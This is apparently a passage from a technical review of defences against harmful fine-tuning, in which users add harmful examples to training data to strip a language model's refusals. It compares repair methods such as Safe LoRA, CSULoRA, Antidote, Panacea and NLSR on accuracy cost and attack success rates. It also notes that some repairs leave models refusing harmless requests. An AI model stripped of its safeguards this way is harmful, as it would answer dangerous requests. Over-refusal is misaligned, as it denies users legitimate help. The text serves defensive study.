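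Later measurements suggest that updates don't concentrate in the strongest directions of $V$. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on either mathematics or harmful answers and projected the updates onto those directions. For both kinds of data, the share of an update's squared length that the projection preserved rose in proportion to the number of directions kept.

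If Safe LoRA's adapters are spread as evenly, the cosine in the selection rule becomes

$$\cos(\Delta W, C\Delta W) \approx \frac{\text{mean of } \sigma_i^2}{\text{root mean square of } \sigma_i^2}$$

The formula no longer contains the user's update, so the threshold would select nearly the same layers for every user, whether or not their data were harmful. Comparing the layers selected for a harmless adapter and a harmful one would test this prediction.

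### Results on dialogue summaries

For their main test of task accuracy, Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned on 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples. They compared Safe LoRA with two defences that mix in safety examples, SafeInstr and Backdoor Enhanced Alignment (the secret prompt), using only ten safety examples for each. They scored summaries of 200 test dialogues with Rouge-1, a version of the usual word-overlap measure.

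| Model and data | Method | Rouge-1 (%) | Accuracy cost (points) | Share of gain kept | Harmfulness rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Before fine-tuning | 34.0 | | | 1.06 |
| With harmful examples | Plain | 50.7 | | | 2.63 |
| | SafeInstr | 50.2 | 0.5 | 97% | 1.32 |
| | Secret prompt | 49.9 | 0.8 | 95% | 1.48 |
| | Safe LoRA | 49.8 | 0.9 | 95% | 1.30 |
| Summaries only | Plain | 49.6 | | | 1.27 |
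| | Safe LoRA | 51.0 | −1.4 | 109% | 1.06 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Before fine-tuning | 28.7 | | | 1.10 |
| With harmful examples | Plain | 49.4 | | | 1.65 |
| | SafeInstr | 48.9 | 0.5 | 98% | 1.24 |
| | Secret prompt | 50.0 | −0.6 | 103% | 1.29 |
| | Safe LoRA | 49.0 | 0.3 | 98% | 1.27 |
| Summaries only | Plain | 49.0 | | | 1.16 |
| | Safe LoRA | 47.6 | 1.4 | 93% | 1.15 |

This is a better test than most because fine-tuning raises the score by 17 to 21 points. Safe LoRA keeps nearly all of that gain, but it isn't clearly better than adding ten safety examples, as SafeInstr does. On Llama-2, Safe LoRA's harmfulness rating is only 0.02 below SafeInstr's, although Hsu and colleagues describe it as at least 0.1 below its rivals'. On Llama-3, SafeInstr has the lowest rating.

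Llama-3 fine-tuned on clean data scores 1.4 points lower with Safe LoRA and is almost no safer. Llama-2 scores 1.4 points higher under the same conditions, so both changes could be noise. If the scores of individual summaries have a standard deviation of about 15 points, the 95% margin on the difference between two independent average scores is about 2.9 points, which is larger than any drop in the table.

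The loss was larger on a Gemma model. Its summary score rose from 32.4% to 50.0% with plain fine-tuning but only to 46.5% with Safe LoRA, which kept 80% of the gain. Safe LoRA lowered the harmfulness rating from 3.80 to 2.21, the lowest of the three defences but still far above the original model's 1.03. The other two defences gave better summaries but were less safe. The secret prompt scored 49.3% with a harmfulness rating of 2.82, and SafeInstr scored 50.5% with a rating of 3.39.

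Hsu and colleagues also varied the amount of harmful data on Llama-2:

| Harmful data | Layers projected (of 64) | Plain Rouge-1 (%) | Safe LoRA Rouge-1 (%) | Harmfulness ratings: plain, Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 46.2 | 49.7 | 1.53, 1.30 |
| 30% | 18 | 50.2 | 48.9 | 3.46, 1.23 |
| 50% | 34 | 48.2 | 49.7 | 3.92, 1.31 |

The first row appears to repeat the main experiment's plain fine-tuning run, which scored 50.7% with a rating of 2.63. The two undefended runs differ by 4.5 points, five times the 0.9 points that Safe LoRA lost in the main experiment. Compared with the run in the first row, Safe LoRA would seem to improve summaries by 3.5 points.

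### Choosing how many layers to project

The threshold $\tau$ controls the trade-off. Hsu and colleagues found that summary quality on Llama-2 tends to fall as Safe LoRA projects more layers. *Safe LoRA* gives the share of layers below each threshold in that experiment, including these:

| Threshold $\tau$ | Layers projected |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3% |
| 0.3 | 6% |
| 0.35 | 11% |
| 0.4 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 48% |
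| 0.6 | 81% |
| 0.8 | 100% |

They chose 0.35, which roughly halved the harmfulness rating and left the summary score less than two points below that of plain fine-tuning. They show the rest of the trade-off only as a curve. Its scale runs down to 32%, just below the original model's 34%, which suggests that projecting every layer removes nearly all of the gain from fine-tuning, as one would expect if the fast version almost deletes the updates it projects.

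Raising the threshold from 0.35 to 0.5 more than quadruples the number of layers projected. Llama-3 needed about 35% of its layers projected, and the experiments with more harmful data used 18 or 34 projected layers instead of 7. A provider doesn't know how much of an upload is harmful, so it can't copy these settings. It would have to try several thresholds on each adapter and measure both safety and task accuracy. Hsu and colleagues appear to have picked 0.35 using the same task they report results on, which would make those results somewhat optimistic.

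In the test with 50% harmful data, the summary score was still 49.7% after 34 of the 64 layers were projected. Summarising in the expected style may therefore need only a small part of the adapter. Llama-2-Chat could already summarise a conversation, and it may have scored low at first partly because its summaries were longer than the human ones or worded differently. Accuracy could fall much more on a task that needs changes in more layers.

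### Why purely harmful data can't show an accuracy cost

Hsu and colleagues' most striking results come from fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples and nothing else. They projected every layer and measured general ability with MT-Bench (out of 10):

| Method | Llama-2 MT-Bench | Llama-2 harmfulness | Llama-3 MT-Bench | Llama-3 harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.31 | 1.06 | 5.18 | 1.10 |
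| Plain fine-tuning | 4.54 | 4.66 | 5.85 | 4.64 |
| SafeInstr | 5.74 | 1.06 | 5.82 | 1.11 |
| Secret prompt | 5.87 | 1.20 | 6.89 | 1.31 |
| Safe LoRA | 6.34 | 1.06 | 5.05 | 1.10 |

The dataset contains no harmless task, so there is no task accuracy to lose. Safe LoRA's scores are almost the same as those in the first row, which a provider could get by deleting the adapter. Safe LoRA therefore looks best on Llama-2, where harmful training had lowered general ability, and worst on Llama-3, where all the other fine-tuned models scored higher than the original. When Hsu and colleagues updated all of Llama-2's weights instead of an adapter, Safe LoRA again brought MT-Bench and harmfulness back to about their original values.

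The Alpaca experiment has a similar weakness. Plain fine-tuning lowered Llama-2's MT-Bench score from 6.31 to 5.06, and Safe LoRA raised it to 5.62 while reducing the harmfulness rating from 2.25 to 1.09. The higher score may only mean that Safe LoRA partly returned the model to its original state. Measuring how well the model learned from Alpaca would require a test on held-out Alpaca examples.

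SafeInstr and the secret prompt gave little or no protection on Alpaca, with ratings of 2.04 and 2.56. But the two methods still had only ten safety examples, now among about 50,000 ordinary ones. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that both methods need enough safety data to work. The 3% they cite as sufficient for SafeInstr would have been about 1,500 examples.

### Does the safety direction matter?

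Safe LoRA can reduce harm without losing task accuracy only if harm and accuracy depend on different parts of the update. Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether they do, using true projections onto the strongest directions of $V$ and, for comparison, onto random directions. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on 20,000 mathematics problems and another on 4,000 harmful answers.

Keeping only the strongest directions preserved more of both the mathematics gain and the harmfulness than keeping the same number of random directions. Any change in the strongest directions seems to have a large effect on the model, whatever the model learned from the data.

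Ponkshe and colleagues then trained on a mixture with 20% harmful data and removed the strongest directions instead. This reduced GSM8K accuracy faster than removing random directions did, but reduced harmfulness at about the same rate. They conclude that linear projections are unlikely to suppress harm without a comparable loss of usefulness.

Their experiments used small models and did not test Safe LoRA's selection of layers, which might still help if harmful training affects some layers more than others. But a more direct test also suggests that the projection works mostly by shrinking the update. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), shrinking each update on Llama-3.1-8B to the length left by a projection like Safe LoRA's, without changing its direction, restored refusals as well as the projection did.

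### CSULoRA: weakening the update gradually

*CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) keeps the idea of a safe subspace but replaces Safe LoRA's all-or-nothing choice for each layer with gradual shrinking. It first finds the output directions and the input directions that account for 95% of the squared size of $V$. Leaving out the weakest directions prevents the projection from becoming the identity.

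Let $P_L$ and $P_R$ be the projections onto these output and input directions. They split each update into four blocks:

- $P_L\,\Delta W\,P_R$, which lies in the safe directions on both sides
- $P_L\,\Delta W\,(I-P_R)$, which lies in them only on the output side
- $(I-P_L)\,\Delta W\,P_R$, which lies in them only on the input side
- $(I-P_L)\,\Delta W\,(I-P_R)$, which lies outside them on both sides

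CSULoRA leaves the first block unchanged. For each other block $\Delta W_b$, it looks for a replacement $X$ that stays close to the original but isn't too large:

$$\min_X \; \frac{1}{2}\|X - \Delta W_b\|_F^2 + \frac{\lambda_b}{2}\|X\|_F^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$X = \frac{\Delta W_b}{1+\lambda_b}, \qquad \lambda_b = \frac{E_b}{E_{\text{safe}} + 0.05\,E_{\text{total}}}$$

Here $E$ is the squared length of a block, of the safe block or of the whole update. Blocks that are large compared with the safe one shrink most. If the safe block holds 10% of the squared length, the two mixed blocks 20% each and the last block 50%, CSULoRA multiplies the mixed blocks by 0.43 and the last by 0.23. The whole update then keeps about 45% of its original length. Even in the most extreme case, a block keeps almost 5% of its length. A final step compresses the result back to the adapter's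 original rank.

Marchenko Breneur and colleagues tested their models on IFEval, an instruction-following test. They had first considered summaries and Alpaca-style answers, but the original and fine-tuned models' text-similarity scores on these were too close. They trained on 19,000 instruction-following examples and 1,000 harmful ones, using a single random seed. The attack success rate is the share of answers without a recognisable refusal.

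| Model | Method | IFEval (%) | Accuracy cost (points) | Share of gain kept | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before fine-tuning | 73.6 | | | 2.7 |
| | Plain | 83.0 | | | 60.6 |
| | Safe LoRA | 80.9 | 2.1 | 78% | 62.1 |
| | CSULoRA | 79.2 | 3.8 | 60% | 1.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Before fine-tuning | 76.5 | | | 2.5 |
| | Plain | 84.4 | | | 48.9 |
| | Safe LoRA | 85.1 | −0.6 | 108% | 4.0 |
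| | CSULoRA | 85.8 | −1.4 | 117% | 1.4 |

On Llama, CSULoRA restores nearly all refusals but removes two-fifths of the gain from the user's training. The paper calls this a drop of "only" 3.76 points, which is small compared with the total score but not with the 9.4-point gain. The choice of test questions alone is unlikely to explain the loss. The share of prompts with every instruction obeyed, IFEval's strictest measure, fell by 5.2 points. With 541 prompts, the margin of error on that difference is about 5.0 points, even if the two scores are treated as independent.

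On Gemma, neither method reduced accuracy, and both restored most refusals. The small gains over plain fine-tuning could be noise.

Safe LoRA's failure on Llama may be due to its settings. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues used the released code's default threshold of 0.5. They also tried 0.35, which selected very few layers and made almost no difference. They don't report results for higher thresholds, which would have projected more layers and might have restored refusals but lowered accuracy. CSULoRA adjusts every layer, so comparing it with Safe LoRA doesn't separate the effect of gradual shrinking from the effect of editing more of the adapter.

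A fairer test would apply both methods to the same layers and add a version that multiplies the whole adapter by a constant. If a constant such as 0.45 kept as much IFEval accuracy and restored as many refusals, a provider could get the same result without computing safe directions. The test should also include harmless requests that sound dangerous, because CSULoRA left both models refusing slightly more often than the originals.

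## Pruning, perturbing and re-tuning a model after fine-tuning

Safe LoRA and CSULoRA compare sets of weights to identify what to repair. Four other methods for repairing a model after fine-tuning rely at least partly on example answers. Antidote deletes weights, Panacea adds a calculated perturbation to them, NLSR copies some from a safer model, and a method from 2026 trains the fine-tuned model a little further on a single refusal.

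In its main tests on Llama-2-7B, Antidote lowers task accuracy by 1.4 to 5.8 points. The other three defences lower it by less than three points in their developers' tests. Training on a single refusal has the smallest reported loss, at most 0.3 points, but it lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy by an average of 15 points when a rival defence's developers tested it on other tasks.

A provider that repairs a model after fine-tuning doesn't have to guess how long the customer will train or at what learning rate, so in principle the same repair could work for every fine-tuning recipe.

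### Antidote: deleting the weights that matter for harmful answers

The provider runs the fine-tuned model on 2,000 harmful prompts with harmful answers, the set $D$ below, and gives each weight $w_j$ a score:

$$h_j = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{X \in D} |w_j| \, \|X_j\|_2$$

Here $X_j$ is the input that the weight multiplies, so a weight scores high if it is large and receives large inputs. The score comes from Wanda, a method that shrinks models by deleting low-scoring weights because they contribute little. Antidote instead sets the highest-scoring fraction $\alpha$ of weights to zero, which takes about two minutes and requires no training.

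The main experiments in *Antidote* used Llama-2-7B and 20% harmful data:

| Task | Plain accuracy (%) | Antidote accuracy (%) | Accuracy cost (points) | Plain harmful score | Antidote harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 95.2 | 93.4 | 1.8 | 79.4 | 64.6 |
| AG News | 92.7 | 88.0 | 4.7 | 79.6 | 69.5 |
| GSM8K | 21.9 | 16.1 | 5.8 | 77.8 | 65.3 |
| AlpacaEval | 43.3 | 41.8 | 1.4 | 73.8 | 60.5 |

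The introduction reports an accuracy loss of up to 1.83%, but that figure is only for SST-2. The loss on GSM8K is a quarter of the plain score. Some averages in the text are also smaller than those in the tables. For example, the average loss over five learning rates on GSM8K is 0.38 points in the text and 3.46 in the table.

The harmful scores remain high partly because the safety-trained model was not very safe before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning at a learning rate too low to change it much, its harmful score was 52.8, so Antidote undoes roughly half the damage on SST-2. The same barely changed model scored 4.3% on GSM8K, and relative to that score, Antidote keeps about 67% of the gain from fine-tuning. Customers with clean SST-2 data lose 2.3 points of accuracy and get no safety benefit, since the harmful score goes from 52.3 to 52.9.

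Accuracy falls faster as the pruning ratio grows. These are the SST-2 results:

| Pruning ratio $\alpha$ | Accuracy (%) | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain fine-tuning) | 95.2 | 79.4 |
| 0.01 | 95.0 | 73.6 |
| 0.05 | 94.5 | 68.7 |
| 0.1 | 93.4 | 64.6 |
| 0.15 | 91.1 | 58.9 |
| 0.25 | 80.1 | 57.0 |

Raising the setting from 0.15 to 0.25 lowers accuracy by 11 points but the harmful score by only 1.9. The stated default is 0.2, but the main SST-2 results are identical to the row for 0.1.

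The researchers used a separate pruning ratio for GSM8K, 0.05, which suggests that they looked at task results when they set it. At that ratio, pruning lowers accuracy by 0.7 points on SST-2 and 5.8 on GSM8K. A provider therefore can't choose a ratio on an easy task and apply it to a harder one.

The score Antidote uses to choose which weights to prune doesn't single out harmful ones very well. Computing it on harmless data instead of harmful data raised the average harmful score after pruning only from 67.4 to 68.5. The weights that matter most for harmful text are apparently much the same as those that matter for any text, which would explain why pruning them lowers accuracy on the user's task.

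The argument for acting last does find some support in a test that varied the length of training on GSM8K:

| Passes over the user's data | Plain accuracy (%) | Lisa accuracy (%) | Antidote accuracy (%) | Harmful scores, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.0 | 4.5 | 13.6 | 76.5, 55.4, 61.5 |
| 5 | 25.8 | 4.5 | 17.8 | 78.9, 54.8, 66.8 |
| 10 | 26.5 | 21.7 | 19.8 | 79.9, 71.5, 66.6 |
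| 20 | 21.9 | 21.9 | 16.1 | 77.8, 73.2, 65.3 |
| 40 | 24.6 | 24.4 | 13.9 | 78.7, 75.0, 63.6 |

Lisa, which acts during fine-tuning, protects the model well only in runs where it learns almost no arithmetic. Antidote's harmful score stays within about five points however long training lasts. Its accuracy loss is less stable, ranging from 5.8 to 10.7 points.

### Panacea: from random noise to a calculated perturbation

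Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Panacea*, first tried a crude repair. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on GSM8K with 10% harmful data, then added random Gaussian noise to the weights. Stronger noise lowered the harmful score, but it also lowered accuracy, which fell to 0.7% at the highest noise level. At that level, the lower harmful score may reflect incoherent answers instead of refusals. Adding noise during safety training had caused a similar loss of accuracy in the Vaccine experiments.

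Panacea replaces the noise with a perturbation aimed at harmful answers. Let $h(w)$ be the loss on harmful answers, as in Booster, and $g(w)$ the loss on the user's data. The objective is

$$\max_w \; \max_{\|\varepsilon\| \le \rho} \; \lambda\,[h(w+\varepsilon) - h(w)] - g(w)$$

The inner problem has the same kind of solution as Vaccine's, except that the perturbation now applies to weights instead of embeddings:

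$$\varepsilon = \rho\,\frac{\nabla h(w)}{\|\nabla h(w)\|}$$

The training program recalculates $\varepsilon$ at every step of the user's fine-tuning and adds the last one to the finished weights. The researchers also multiplied that final perturbation by different factors. The table compares the results with random noise:

| Change to the weights after training | GSM8K accuracy (%) | Harmful score |
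|---|---|---|
| None, after plain fine-tuning | 16.2 | 45.8 |
| Random noise, strongest level | 0.7 | below 45.8 |
| Panacea, half strength | 17.8 | 32.9 |
| Panacea, default strength | 16.7 | 20.1 |
| Panacea, double strength | 15.1 | 8.3 |
| Panacea, five times the strength | 6.3 | 2.1 |

The direction of the perturbation probably accounts for most of the difference. Panacea's default perturbation has a length of 1. If the random noise was added to the adapter's 25 million weights, with the stated level as its standard deviation, its length would range from about 5 at the weakest level to about 500 at the strongest. Nearly all of that movement would be unrelated to harmful answers but would still disturb the rest of the model.

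On other tasks, the default strength lowered accuracy slightly or not at all:

| Task | Plain accuracy (%) | Panacea accuracy (%) | Accuracy cost (points) | Plain harmful score | Panacea harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 94.0 | 92.8 | 1.3 | 55.5 | 32.2 |
| AG News | 83.5 | 81.1 | 2.4 | 54.3 | 44.5 |
| AlpacaEval | 46.2 | 48.1 | −1.9 | 23.1 | 18.7 |

Each of these differences could be due to chance. The largest reported loss was 2.8 points, on GSM8K with Llama-2-7B-Chat, where the harmful score fell only from 47.2 to 35.7. With clean GSM8K data, Llama-2-7B lost 1.4 points.

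Panacea changes the user's training and makes it take two and a half times as long, so it isn't strictly a post-hoc repair. These changes to training may be unnecessary. Without the final perturbation, the Panacea model had a harmful score of 44.3 and an accuracy of 16.0%, almost the same as after plain fine-tuning. Cutting $\lambda$ to a tenth of its default also made little difference, with a harmful score of 22.5 and an accuracy of 16.8%. A provider could probably get most of the benefit by fine-tuning normally and then taking one step in the direction that raises the harmful loss.

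The sweeps of $\rho$ and $\lambda$ used GSM8K, the same task as the main results, so task data informed the choice of strength. A $\lambda$ ten times the default lowered accuracy to 8.7%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the best $\rho$ may vary between datasets and models, so a provider would need some of the customer's held-out data to tune it.

### NLSR: transplanting weights from a safer model

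Deleting a weight removes whatever the user's training put there and leaves nothing in its place. In *NLSR*, Yi, Zheng and colleagues instead replace the weight with the corresponding one from a safer reference model. They call these weights "neurons", though each is a single entry in an adapter matrix.

They build the reference model by extrapolation. Let $W_0$ be an adapter from ordinary supervised safety training and $W_a$ one from preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. The reference adapter is

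$$W_e = (1+\beta)\,W_a - \beta\,W_0$$

With the default $\beta = 0.9$, an entry that is 0.10 in $W_0$ and 0.12 in $W_a$ becomes 0.138, so the reference moves further in the direction that preference training moved the model.

The repair then has three steps:

1. Find a low-rank version of each reference adapter matrix that best reproduces its outputs on safety data, and mark the 20% of entries with the largest values.
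2. Compare the marked entries in each layer with the same entries in the user's model.
3. Copy the reference entries into roughly half of the layers, chosen at random but with a preference for those that differ most.

The printed formula for the third step also drops every product of a marked entry in one adapter matrix and an unmarked entry in the other. These make up about a third of all the products in a repaired layer. The code may swap the entries instead, which would keep these products.

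The tests used Llama-3-8B with 1,000 user examples, 5% of them harmful:

| Task | Plain accuracy (%) | NLSR accuracy (%) | Accuracy cost (points) | Plain harmful score | NLSR harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 94.8 | 95.2 | −0.4 | 56.6 | 20.4 |
| AG News | 88.8 | 87.8 | 1.0 | 55.7 | 19.7 |
| GSM8K | 51.0 | 55.6 | −4.6 | 53.2 | 15.4 |

The gain on GSM8K is uncertain. With 1,000 test questions, the margin of error would be about 4.4 points. Another table in the same paper gives an accuracy of 53.0% and a harmful score of 25.1 for the same stated settings. The two AG News harmful scores also differ by about ten points.

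Choosing the right entries matters much more here than it does for Antidote. On SST-2, copying random entries lowered the harmful score from 56.6 to 46.1, while copying the marked entries lowered it to 20.4.

The comparison with plain fine-tuning favours NLSR, because its reference model has been pushed beyond the safety training that the user's model received. When Yi and colleagues copied entries from the ordinary preference-trained model instead, the harmful score on GSM8K rose from 25.1 to 41.5, and accuracy rose from 53.0% to 54.6%. A fairer baseline would start plain fine-tuning from the reference model. If that run were nearly as safe as NLSR, most of the benefit would come from better safety training, and the provider wouldn't need to repair the model afterwards.

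NLSR also depends on preference training. On a model with only supervised safety training, it lowered the harmful score from 53.3 to 46.6 and SST-2 accuracy from 94.9% to 93.6%. The researchers chose $\beta$ using general ability tests and harmful prompts, and used the same default settings for all three tasks. There is therefore no sign that they tuned the strength on each user task.

### Re-tuning on a single refusal

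Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, train the fine-tuned model for ten passes on one example, which pairs a question about bypassing security checks with a two-sentence refusal. These ten small updates take a minute or two.

To find the example, they searched 256 candidates for one that satisfies two aims. Let $\theta_0$ be the original safe model, $\theta^*$ the fine-tuned model and $\theta$ the repaired one. Leaving out a term that regularises the selection, the search minimises

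$$\mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{harmful}} \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\theta_0} \| \pi_\theta) + \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{task}} \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\theta^*} \| \pi_\theta)$$

Both terms are KL penalties like SafeGrad's. The first favours an example that restores the original model's answers to harmful prompts, and the second favours one that leaves answers on the user's task unchanged. The search therefore uses task data, though the researchers used the same example in all their main experiments.

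The table shows results after training on a user task mixed with 100 harmful examples. The scores for database queries (SQL) and summaries again measure word overlap.

| Model | Task | Before (%) | Plain (%) | Repaired (%) | Attack success rates (%): plain, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SQL | 26.4 | 97.3 | 97.1 | 96.7, 0.0 |
| | GSM8K | 76.7 | 84.7 | 84.7 | 93.6, 0.0 |
| | Summaries | 42.5 | 71.3 | 71.2 | 99.1, 0.0 |
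| Mistral-7B | SQL | 12.8 | 85.3 | 85.3 | 98.2, 17.0 |
| | GSM8K | 28.5 | 51.2 | 51.1 | 97.0, 17.3 |
| | Summaries | 39.5 | 61.8 | 61.8 | 98.5, 17.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SQL | 78.3 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 99.4, 10.3 |
| | GSM8K | 70.6 | 80.3 | 80.2 | 96.4, 10.0 |
| | Summaries | 51.2 | 73.5 | 73.4 | 99.1, 10.6 |

The repaired models keep at least 99% of the gain from fine-tuning in every case, including those where the gain was 70 points. With clean user data, the largest loss was 0.3 points. Raising the number of harmful examples to 1,000 changed little. The GPT-4.1 test used ten examples, the minimum OpenAI's service accepts. In that test, the SQL score fell from 100.0% to 99.8%, and the attack success rate fell from 12.4% to 0.0%.

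Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to two properties of the safety gradient. In each weight matrix, a few directions account for most of the gradient, and one example's directions overlap strongly with those of the whole safety set. The first property is a weak explanation, because a single example's gradient can't have a higher rank than the number of tokens in the example. Any short example, even one unrelated to safety, would therefore give a low-rank gradient.

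Too strong a repair lowers task accuracy. Adding more safety examples hardly improved safety but noticeably lowered the SQL score. In a related experiment, the researchers directly applied the main directions of the safety gradient at different strengths. The attack success rate was close to zero above a strength of 0.8, but above 1.2 the model began refusing harmless requests and its task score fell quickly. The repaired models in the table also refuse more harmful prompts than the originals did. Mistral's attack success rate was 23.6% before any fine-tuning and about 17% after the repair. The paper does not test harmless requests that sound dangerous.

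### A retest with much larger losses

Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026), in *HyperSafe*, tried the single-example repair on twelve other tasks, after fine-tuning on data with no deliberately harmful examples. The table gives five of the tasks and the average of all twelve:

| Task | Llama-3-8B: before, plain, repaired (%) | Qwen2-7B: before, plain, repaired (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 39.1, 87.2, 87.2 | 79.0, 88.4, 88.5 |
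| ARC (science questions) | 87.7, 86.6, 18.8 | 89.2, 91.3, 91.5 |
| HellaSwag | 41.2, 89.4, 87.0 | 67.5, 93.2, 58.0 |
| NQ-Open (short factual answers) | 35.6, 77.4, 55.9 | 30.3, 54.8, 23.7 |
| OpenHermes (open-ended instructions) | 24.8, 54.9, 16.4 | 35.9, 57.2, 54.6 |
| Average of twelve tasks | 47.7, 69.3, 54.0 | 53.4, 73.0, 66.6 |

On average, Llama kept 29% of the gain and Qwen 67%. The two models lost accuracy on different tasks, so a provider couldn't predict the losses from the type of task. On ARC, Llama scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, although the original model already scored 87.7%. The repair must have removed an ability that had little to do with the user's training, or left the model refusing the questions or answering in the wrong format.

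Both sets of results could be right, because they have no task in common and *HyperSafe* doesn't give the example, the learning rate or the number of passes used in the retest. A stronger correction in the retest than in the original tests would explain why Llama's average harmful score fell from 22.4 to 0.7, well below the original model's 4.0. Repeating the retest with the published settings, and counting how many wrong answers were refusals, would show whether this explanation is right.

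### Safety on prompts unlike those in the repair

A repair can also fail by restoring refusals only for prompts like those used in the repair. In Panacea's main tests, the repair data, the attacker's data and the test prompts all came from BeaverTails. Wang and colleagues also tested it on AdvBench, a separate set of harmful prompts. With 10% harmful data from BeaverTails, Panacea lowered the harmful score from 17.7 to 1.5. When the attacker's examples came from another collection, it lowered the score only from 84.8 to 41.7. GSM8K accuracy in that run was 17.1%, compared with 15.9% for plain fine-tuning.

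NLSR did better on unfamiliar prompts, lowering the harmful score on HarmBench, another separate set, from 76.1 to 23.3 with 10% harmful data. The success of the single-example repair depended on the example's subject. After training on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an attack success rate of 95.2%. A general refusal lowered this to 0.3% or less, but a refusal about malware lowered it only to 16.4%, and one about personal financial advice to 15.2%.

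HyperSafe leaves the fine-tuned model's weights unchanged and adds a small network that reads the model's hidden states and blocks any prompt it classifies as harmful. Aliev and colleagues report harmful scores below 1 on all twelve tasks, with an average accuracy loss of 0.8 points on Llama and 0.2 on Qwen. Most of Llama's loss comes from two tasks, AG News and Dolly (a set of general instructions), which each lost about 3.5 points. The network probably blocked harmless prompts in those tasks, since any prompt it lets through gets the fine-tuned model's usual answer.

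## Defences retested by others and defences combined

Like the single-example repair, some other defences had a different effect on task accuracy when other researchers tested them. People who propose a new defence usually run a few older ones for comparison, and these runs are the closest the field has to independent replication. In papers from 2026, Booster's effect ranges from a gain of more than 5 points to a loss of nearly 12, and Lisa's from almost no loss to a loss of 10.6.

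A provider can also use two defences at once, since many of them act at different stages. In the few published tests, adding a second defence usually lowered accuracy by no more than a point or two, unless the second was very strong. Most of these tests used SST-2, where nearly every defence appears to reduce accuracy only slightly.

### Five older defences in other people's experiments

*GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares a new data filter with SafeInstr and Safe LoRA. The table combines its results with comparison runs by Lu and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues. It includes only runs that can be compared with a score for plain fine-tuning on the same data. The last column gives harmful scores for Lu and Nguyen and attack success rates for Chen and Hu, so its figures aren't comparable across all four papers.

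| Defence | Retested by | Model and task | *p* | Plain accuracy (%) | Defended accuracy (%) | Accuracy cost (points) | Harm (%): plain, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | Lu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, SST-2 | 0.1 | 94.6 | 92.6 | 2.1 | 67.8, 61.4 |
| | | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 0.1 | 82.8 | 75.1 | 7.7 | 71.1, 64.3 |
| | Nguyen and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, SST-2 | 0.2 | 92.7 | 91.7 | 1.0 | 36.3, 44.2 |
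| | | Llama-2-7B, GSM8K | 0.2 | 10.9 | 11.7 | −0.8 | 23.9, 23.6 |
| | | Qwen-2-7B, GSM8K | 0.2 | 64.7 | 62.2 | 2.5 | 14.5, 18.2 |
| | | Gemma-2-9B, GSM8K | 0.2 | 56.7 | 54.4 | 2.4 | 32.1, 38.2 |
| Lisa | Lu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, SST-2 | 0.1 | 94.6 | 94.3 | 0.3 | 67.8, 52.5 |
| | | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 0.1 | 82.8 | 72.2 | 10.6 | 71.1, 40.4 |
| | Nguyen and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, SST-2 | 0.2 | 92.7 | 92.5 | 0.2 | 36.3, 22.9 |
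| | | Llama-2-7B, GSM8K | 0.2 | 10.9 | 9.2 | 1.7 | 23.9, 5.9 |
| | | Qwen-2-7B, GSM8K | 0.2 | 64.7 | 63.9 | 0.8 | 14.5, 3.9 |
| | | Gemma-2-9B, GSM8K | 0.2 | 56.7 | 55.0 | 1.8 | 32.1, 13.0 |
| | Chen and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B, GSM8K | 0.09 | 86.8 | 78.5 | 8.3 | 87.9, 19.1 |
| | | Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 0.09 | 72.3 | 65.0 | 7.2 | 91.4, 24.2 |
| | | Qwen-2.5-7B, OpenBookQA | 0.09 | 83.7 | 78.9 | 4.8 | 40.3, 18.8 |
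| Booster | Lu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, SST-2 | 0.1 | 94.6 | 92.9 | 1.7 | 67.8, 59.8 |
| | | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 0.1 | 82.8 | 76.2 | 6.6 | 71.1, 71.5 |
| | Nguyen and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, SST-2 | 0.2 | 92.7 | 92.6 | 0.1 | 36.3, 14.3 |
| | | Llama-2-7B, GSM8K | 0.2 | 10.9 | 16.3 | −5.4 | 23.9, 9.1 |
| | | Qwen-2-7B, GSM8K | 0.2 | 64.7 | 68.6 | −4.0 | 14.5, 2.2 |
| | | Gemma-2-9B, GSM8K | 0.2 | 56.7 | 59.0 | −2.2 | 32.1, 22.1 |
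| SafeInstr | Chen and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B, GSM8K | 0.09 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 0.5 | 87.9, 73.6 |
| | | Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 0.09 | 72.3 | 72.2 | 0.1 | 91.4, 82.0 |
| | Hu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, summaries | 0.09 | 53 | 52 | 1 | 98, 93 |
| | | Llama-3.1-8B, AG News | 0.09 | 92 | 92 | 0 | 99, 93 |
| | | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 0.09 | 83 | 83 | 0 | 97, 96 |
| Safe LoRA | Hu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, summaries | 0.09 | 53 | 52 | 1 | 98, 99 |
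| | | Llama-3.1-8B, AG News | 0.09 | 92 | 90 | 2 | 99, 94 |
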